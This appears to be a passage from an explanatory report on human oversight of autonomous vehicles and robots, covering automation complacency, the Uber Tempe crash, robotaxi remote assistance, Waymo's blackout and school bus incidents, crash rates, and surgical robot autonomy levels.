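Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane so quickly. He recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has located all vulnerable road users, including any under the car. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, about 3 seconds after the car first stopped, but it was already pulling over. They would have needed more time to assess the scene, but probably not enough to hold up much traffic. Koopman also argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented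 the dragging.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 because of a software defect. According to a document from the regulator, NHTSA, the software could try to pull the car out of traffic after some collisions when the car should have stayed still.

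## How monitoring affects human attention, judgement and skill

Koopman suggests that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but the driver would have had to be watching and know what to do. Supervising a machine that rarely fails can make people worse at both. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation, drawing on industrial process plants and aircraft flight decks.

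Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. But they have spent most of their time watching, and manual skills deteriorate without use. A practised operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then struggles to tell whether strange readings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

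Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm can't do that. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice. She also worried that plants were relying on supervisors who had learned the job as manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

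Three problems can arise when people monitor an autonomous system: their attention falls when little happens, they accept the system's mistakes or overlook what it leaves out, and their skills fade. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

### Watching for rare events

Norman Mackworth studied attention in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators had missed signals on their screens. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours, one step per second. About 12 times every half hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it. They missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

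Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's work, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails.

A road is more interesting than a blank dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply to drivers. But Mackworth's subjects had something to report every two or three minutes, while a driver may supervise good software for weeks before it makes a dangerous mistake. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so better software can make the car and driver together less safe.

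Suppose a car's software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 km and the driver corrects 99 percent of these errors, so one gets through every 100,000 km. An update reduces the rate to one error every 10,000 km, but the driver relaxes and corrects only 85 percent. One error now gets through about every 67,000 km, even though the software makes a tenth as many. The update improves safety only if the driver still corrects more than 90 percent of the errors.

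### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias can affect people even when they are alert. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The gap reflects both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones, but the 20 percent figure is hard to explain unless many radiologists gave up a judgement they could have made themselves.

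People can also miss what the machine fails to point out. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when using polyp-detection software. A driver supervising a car mostly risks this kind of error, because the car gives no sign of a hazard it has not detected.

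### Doctors who stopped using AI for the day

Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors' unaided performance at four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. The clinics switched the software on or off according to the date. The researchers compared how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after its introduction.

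| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The last row of the table shows that doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, even though this kind of software raises the detection rate by about 8 points in randomised trials. The software may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and clinics used the spare capacity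 to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, so the doctors may also have been in more of a hurry. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, and no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to lose the skill of finding polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it, which is closer to a loss of attention than of skill.

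Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, took the opposite view of the long-term effect in its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, and then tested all of them without it, would help settle the matter.

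### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with one operator behind the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline based on the car's data and cabin video.

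| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
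| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision, not just reduce the impact.

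All of this left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

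The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. It also criticised several of Uber's decisions. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one, who had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, even though occasional checks had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The company had no safety division, and it had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

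Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Watching a television show is a choice, unlike the lapses Mackworth measured, but the 18 other violations suggest that many people in that job were tempted to do the same. The operator had supervised the route 73 times and had little reason to expect the next few seconds to be different.

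### Does supervised driver assistance prevent crashes?

Millions of drivers now do a similar job, without the training, in cars with Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches. In an early study, HLDI (2019), an American institute that analyses insurance losses, concluded that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, though the institute could not explain how.

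Later studies were less favourable. In BMW and Mini cars, forward collision warning with automatic emergency braking was associated with 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and with 25 percent fewer when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. AutoInformed reported that BMW's Level 2 system brought no further significant reduction. The data did not show whether the system was on at the time or what kind of road the car was on.

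The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) therefore turned to police records, which let the researchers focus on rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the types that such systems might prevent (Automotive Dive). BMWs with the Level 2 system crashed about as often as those with only lane departure prevention. Nissans with ProPILOT had fewer crashes on motorways, but also on slow local roads, where drivers would seldom have used it, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. The institute's president compared partial automation to conveniences such as "power windows or heated seats".

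These results come from older systems made by two companies, and they do not show that supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving. By contrast, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites a study in which emergency braking combined with collision warning cut rear-end crashes by about half. With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes, so boredom does not affect the monitoring.

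In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after reviewing 956 crashes. It found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving it let them hand over, and that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. Crashes continued after the update, so NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

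Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also requires constant supervision. NHTSA began investigating 2.4 million cars with the system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later, it opened a preliminary inquiry into 2.88 million cars over 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

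Such counts can reveal a defect, but they cannot show whether the system makes driving safer overall. That would require crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads with and without it. Individual crashes can be just as hard to interpret. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that, according to Tesla's data, driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median and killed a man. This does not establish whether the driver was watching. Campbell (2026) described another fatal crash in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The driver in that case had intervened, but an intervention can itself be the mistake.

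### Keeping supervisors alert and in practice

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would have detected within minutes that the Tempe operator was looking away from the road. Sensors in the steering wheel are easier to fool. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews with 103 Tesla users, who reported that drivers could easily get around the hands-on-wheel checks. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB welcomed this change but gave no figures on whether it worked.

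However, drivers who are watching the road may still fail to act. Victor and colleagues showed this in 2018 with drivers who supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. Neither the reminders nor advance information about the system's limits corrected that expectation.

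Mackworth's results are the best argument for shorter shifts. Uber cut its driving limit from 10 hours to 4, with a break after 2. This may reduce fatigue, but it would not have helped in Tempe, where the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no sign that she was tired. If attention begins to fall within half an hour, two hours is still too long, and much shorter stints would be expensive. In a private car, there may be nobody else to take over.

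Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. This should help with skills that fade from lack of use, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell, whatever the cause, even though they regularly worked unaided. Routine practice also does little to prepare people for rare emergencies, and no simulator can cover them all. Bainbridge therefore favoured teaching general problem-solving strategies over drilling particular responses.

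Seeded test events are artificial hazards that give a supervisor something to find. The case for them is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for a target in cluttered images missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, but 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. Airport security uses seeded tests by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The method could also suit people who watch screens, provided that a test never hides a real hazard, but a car on a public road cannot safely fake a failure to brake. Bainbridge warned that if designers deliberately made a computer fail more often, operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and had the extra work of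 checking the computer.

Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the system. Uber moved towards automatic responses when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in the car, but it also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second delay from its own software.

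## Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

A robotaxi has no supervisor on board. The company employs remote agents in an office who help when a car sends a request. These agents do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours, which can make a supervisor's attention drift. But they have not been following the scene when a request arrives, and they have to understand it within seconds from the car's sensor data.

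Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from an investigation by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and his office published the seven replies together. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Gerardo Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. In these letters, the companies are describing their own systems to a critic.

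### One request, from the car to the agent and back

Waymo's letter describes the process in the most detail:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane. It may send a request even if its software could confidently carry on.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The agent reviews the situation and enters an answer.
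4. Meanwhile, the car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an answer arrives.
5. If the answer does arrive in time, the software decides whether to use it. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo gave no exact figure and no worst case, although Markey had asked for both.

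### Answers, approvals, suggested paths and remote driving

Remote agents can influence a car in several ways, each of which leaves the software with a different amount of control. An agent can answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and let the car make its own plan. An agent can also approve a plan the car has already made so that it can proceed, or suggest a path that the car had not found or would not have chosen. All of these count as remote assistance because the car still steers and brakes, whereas in remote driving a person does so from a distance.

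The main job of May Mobility's agents is to approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre, and an agent accepts it or suggests another. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan, usually after stopping. If a hotel entrance is jammed, for instance, the agent may tell the car to make two lane changes and go round instead of waiting.

| Company | The most an agent can do | Reported one-way delay | Agents' location and licence |
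|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Suggest a path; a tool not yet used on the road can move a stopped car at 3 km/h | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines; local licence |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 16 km/h, as a last resort | Not given | Texas and California; US licence held for 3 years |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | US; US licence |
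| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania; US licence |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan; US licence |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path or tell the car to stop | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Nevada; US licence, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | US; US licence |

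Some of the details about delays and licences come from follow-up questions reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the investigation report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving in service. Its agents first try other commands, such as nudging the car a short way forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, an agent can take over once the car has stopped or nearly stopped. Tesla allows this because a badly placed car would otherwise have to wait for Tesla staff or the emergency services to move it.

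An incident in Austin shows the problem Tesla has in mind. Early on 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting, a Waymo robotaxi stopped sideways across a road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and take the wheel. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences. A remote driver might have cleared the road sooner, though backing a car out of a crowd through a camera link can be dangerous.

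An intruder could also do more with a remote driving link than with one that carries only advice. Aurora argued that nobody can hijack its trucks through the remote link, because its design does not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. An intruder who could send only false advice would still need the truck's software to accept it.

Agents also help after collisions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars near her school. The car stopped in its lane. An agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). This is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash. However, Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull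 over after a collision "with or without" an agent's confirmation, which is safe only if the software can tell that nobody is under the car.

### How much delay matters

The delays in the table measure only how long data takes to travel. For Waymo, the round trip takes about 0.3 seconds to an agent in the United States and 0.5 seconds to one in the Philippines. Markey's office called the overseas delay a safety risk. It could be one in remote driving, because in 0.3 seconds a car travels about 4 metres at 50 km/h, and 1.3 metres even at Tesla's limit of 16 km/h. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of this length can make remote driving dangerous.

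With remote assistance, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay matters much less, because the agent takes seconds to look and reply. The age of the agent's information when the car acts on it matters more. If a bus puts out its stop arm during the four seconds an agent takes to answer, an answer that was correct when the agent looked is wrong by the time it arrives. No federal standard for remote assistance limits the time from the agent's look to the car's action, or even the network delay.

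All the companies that discussed lost connections said their vehicles would stop safely on their own by reaching a minimal risk condition. Markey's office took this as a sign that the vehicles depend on remote help, while the companies presented it as proof that they do not. Both readings are partly right, because a car that can always stop safely does not need an agent to avoid a crash but may need one to finish the trip or get out of other people's way.

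### Who answers

Roughly half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. Markey's office objects that drivers can get a foreign licence without being tested on American road rules.

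This is a reasonable concern, especially for questions about what a signal means. But neither Waymo nor the senator has published error rates for the two groups, and the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan. A licence test is also an indirect measure of the skill that matters here, which is reading an unfamiliar scene on a screen.

Working conditions vary at least as much. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures its agents by "correctness and handling time", and Motional also tracks how quickly its agents resolve a request. Speed matters when a car is blocking traffic, but a target for handling time could encourage agents to answer before they have understood the scene. As a safeguard, Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately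 after a mistake, until the agent has retrained.

In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. It confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide and that its agents assisted the vehicles instead of driving them. This is useful evidence about procedures, but a company can follow the guide and still have agents who are often wrong.

### How often do cars need help?

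None of the seven companies told Markey how often its agents intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". Motional came closest, saying that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6 percent. Those percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

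Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests would mislead, because its cars often ask for help they do not need and then solve the problem themselves. This is a fair objection to counting requests as failures, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan. To judge whether agents reduce risk, outsiders would also need to know how often the agents' answers were wrong and how the cars responded to those answers.

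Public figures allow a rough upper estimate of how many requests Waymo's remote agents could answer per ride. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or 3.5 per ride. The real number is probably far lower, because agents do pause and some of the 70 deal with collisions and towing.

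The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, in 15 metropolitan areas. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported that the 2,895 vehicles in the regulator's school bus inquiry were nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, which implies a total of about 3,900 or slightly more. No newer count of agents seems to be public. If there were still 70, each would now cover about 55 to 65 vehicles. Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile as the software improves, so a rising ratio of vehicles to agents does not by itself indicate danger.

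### When many cars ask at once

A ratio of agents to cars that works on an ordinary day can fail badly on an unusual day. Suppose that 3,000 cars each send a request every 30 minutes on average and that an agent needs 30 seconds to handle one. The fleet averages 100 requests a minute, and 70 agents can handle 140. If the requests are independent, they will exceed 140 in only about one minute every ten days, and the agents will soon catch up.

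Now suppose the traffic lights fail across part of a city, and 800 cars there each send a request every two minutes, for a total of 400 requests a minute. The agents still clear 140 a minute, so the backlog grows by 260 a minute, even if the rest of the fleet sends no requests.

The backlog's growth would soon slow if each car waited for its answer before asking anything else, because waiting cars send no new requests. The backlog would level off with 520 of the 800 cars, nearly two-thirds, waiting an average of 3.7 minutes each, even though the agents were working as fast as ever. Keeping up with 400 requests a minute would take 200 agents, and on most days 150 of them would have nothing to do.

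Staffing for average demand plus some margin works when requests are unrelated, because they are then spread out over time. A blackout, a flood or a faulty software update causes many requests at once, so a margin sized for random variation is far too small. The same event may also slow the remote agents down, because the scenes are unfamiliar and the cars get in each other's way. If one robotaxi is blocking three others, helping those three first is no use because they can't move until the first one does.

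### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and the company eventually suspended its service. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency crews removed at least two.

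At least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The cars already had a rule to treat intersections with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may still "occasionally request a confirmation check" before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo added that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. City officials said one response took almost an hour.

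In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three possible causes before Waymo had given its own account. The blackout might have cut the wireless links, the cars might have rejected all of the agents' suggestions, or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when there were more than its agents could handle. Waymo's account best fits the third. Smith also questioned whether a car should be called Level 4 if it pauses to wait in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

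Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. That caution made sense when the queue was short, but a wait of several minutes in an intersection makes getting help riskier and more disruptive. Under the asking rule, cars should therefore request help less readily as the queue grows. If they keep the same threshold during a blackout, they will request help that is no longer worth the wait.

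The company's main fix was to send information about power cuts to the whole fleet, so that cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This suits a problem with a shared cause, because one message replaces thousands of separate questions. But an error in that message could affect every intersection, rather than just the one where a single car needs help. The fix also helps only in emergencies that somebody has anticipated well enough to write the message.

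Waymo also promised more training for emergency crews and hotline staff, and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, it declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, when it would have more capacity to respond, or the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. It had published the worldwide figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles two weeks earlier, but these do not show how many people were available for San Francisco on the night its cars obstructed traffic.

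### The school bus in Austin

In the Austin school bus incident of 12 January 2026, the agent answered promptly enough but incorrectly. The bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, a five-lane road with no central divider, at about 7:55 on a clear morning. After the Waymo car stopped for the bus, three human-driven cars passed the bus in the next lane.

A fourth vehicle passed the Waymo car on the right while the car waited for the agent in Michigan to answer its query about the signals. The agent answered "No", the Waymo car set off past the bus, and the driver behind followed.

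The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent's location makes a foreign licence unlikely. A network delay of a fraction of a second is not a convincing explanation either, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. The agent may have misread the image, or the lights and arms may have been hard to see in it. Four drivers passing the bus could also have made the signals seem off, though this is only a guess.

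Waymo had already fixed a different fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes earlier violations to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The November update made the cars prioritise staying stopped.

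The Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes when the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370 reported that the NTSB later added another, from 25 March. The number that involved a remote agent is not public. St-Pierre reported in November that Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a witness.

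The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo declined and said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. He pointed out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking data to steer them away from buses. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, arriving in early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB has published only a preliminary account so far.

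### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. Waymo wrote that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe paths, and that it checks this in every software release. It cited a video in which a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Markey's office replied that the Austin incident casts doubt on the claim.

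The claim is more believable for some kinds of advice than for others. When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it against its sensor data and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. But when the car sends the agent a question that its software cannot answer, it may have nothing to check the agent's answer against.

As far as the preliminary account shows, nobody was in the car's path in Austin, so a check for collisions would not have stopped the car from passing the bus. But the law requires drivers to stop for a school bus before any child steps out, because once a child does, it may be too late to brake.

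A car could still protect itself against a wrong answer by treating it as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose that its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 percent, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16 percent

If passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below 0.1 percent. A second "No" from another agent would reduce that chance only to about 0.4 percent. This figure assumes that the two agents' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if both look at the same image. The car should therefore keep waiting until the arms fold in or the bus leaves.

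These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer. If the car's initial estimate had been less certain, one "No" would count for more. But the example shows why always accepting the agent's answer can be worse than not asking when the car's first response was already cautious. A sensible rule would let an agent's answer make the car more cautious immediately, but require stronger evidence before making it less cautious. Near a school bus, such a rule usually causes only a short delay. In the blackout, the same caution would have left more cars stopped in intersections, so the rule has to vary with the situation.

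### Crash rates

Neither of these failures shows up in a count of crashes, and on that measure Waymo's record is good. The company's latest comparison covers more than 270 million miles (about 435 million km) driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

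According to Waymo, that last figure means 55 fewer crashes than expected, so the cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Because chance can strongly affect such a small count, 3 crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 percent, if the human benchmark is right.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of the company, published its own study in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles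 in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the overall result.

The institute's percentage and Waymo's are not directly comparable because they cover different distances and count different kinds of crash. Both also depend on a fair comparison with human driving. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on automated vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Still, an outside group and the company both found substantially fewer crashes, so the advantage is unlikely to come only from how Waymo counts them.

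These results apply to the car together with its remote support. Agents were on duty for all of those miles, and the observed crash rate is consistent with them preventing many crashes, preventing none or causing a few. Comparing the car with human drivers cannot show which of these happened. As with the surgeon and the robot, that would require comparing the car with remote support to the car without it.

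Waymo may already have the data to compare its cars' decisions with those of its remote agents. Its cars resolve most requests for help before an answer arrives, so if agents still finish those answers, the logs could contain many cases with both decisions. Reviewers could judge both without knowing which was the car's, to estimate how often each is wrong in the situations that trigger a request and how often both make the same mistake. These cases would exclude the hardest requests, which the car could not resolve alone, so Waymo would also have to replay those in simulation without the agent's answer.

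The crash rate would still exclude the 40 minutes that the ambulance waited in San Francisco and any harm to the patient it was meant to reach.

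## Surgical robots and control shared with a surgeon

Few autonomous machines have a supervisor as well qualified and as close by as a surgical robot does. The surgeon has usually planned the operation, is a few metres from the patient, and can often finish by hand if the robot stops, whereas a robotaxi's remote agent has seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar street. But the inside of the body is harder to model than a street, and the surgeon may have very little time to prevent a mistake once an instrument is touching tissue.

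### How surgery differs from driving

Soft tissue moves with every breath and changes shape when an instrument pushes on it. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that autonomous functions will arrive late in chest surgery for this reason, and because large blood vessels lie so close to the instruments. Pore, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a further problem with catheters in *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-Assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures*. A catheter rubs against the vessel wall along part of its length, generally out of view. Because of friction and slack, a push at the outer end may not move the tip at all, or may move it much further than expected, so the tip's position can't be determined just by measuring exactly how far the robot has pushed.

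Stopping is also less useful as a fallback in surgery. A driverless car can usually reduce the danger by stopping, but a robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves an anaesthetised patient with an open wound. The right way to stop also depends on the instrument. A cutter should stop cutting, but a clamp on a bleeding vessel should stay closed. A grasper that holds the bowel rigidly in place may tear it when the patient breathes. Because no single stopped state is suitable throughout an operation, the fallback is usually the surgeon.

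### Levels of autonomy for medical robots

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. The examples below come mostly from later surveys.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls every movement | Da Vinci in ordinary use |
| 1: Robot assistance | Guides or limits a movement | Keeps continuous control | Spine robots that hold a drill guide |
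| 2: Task autonomy | Carries out one task | Defines and starts the task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
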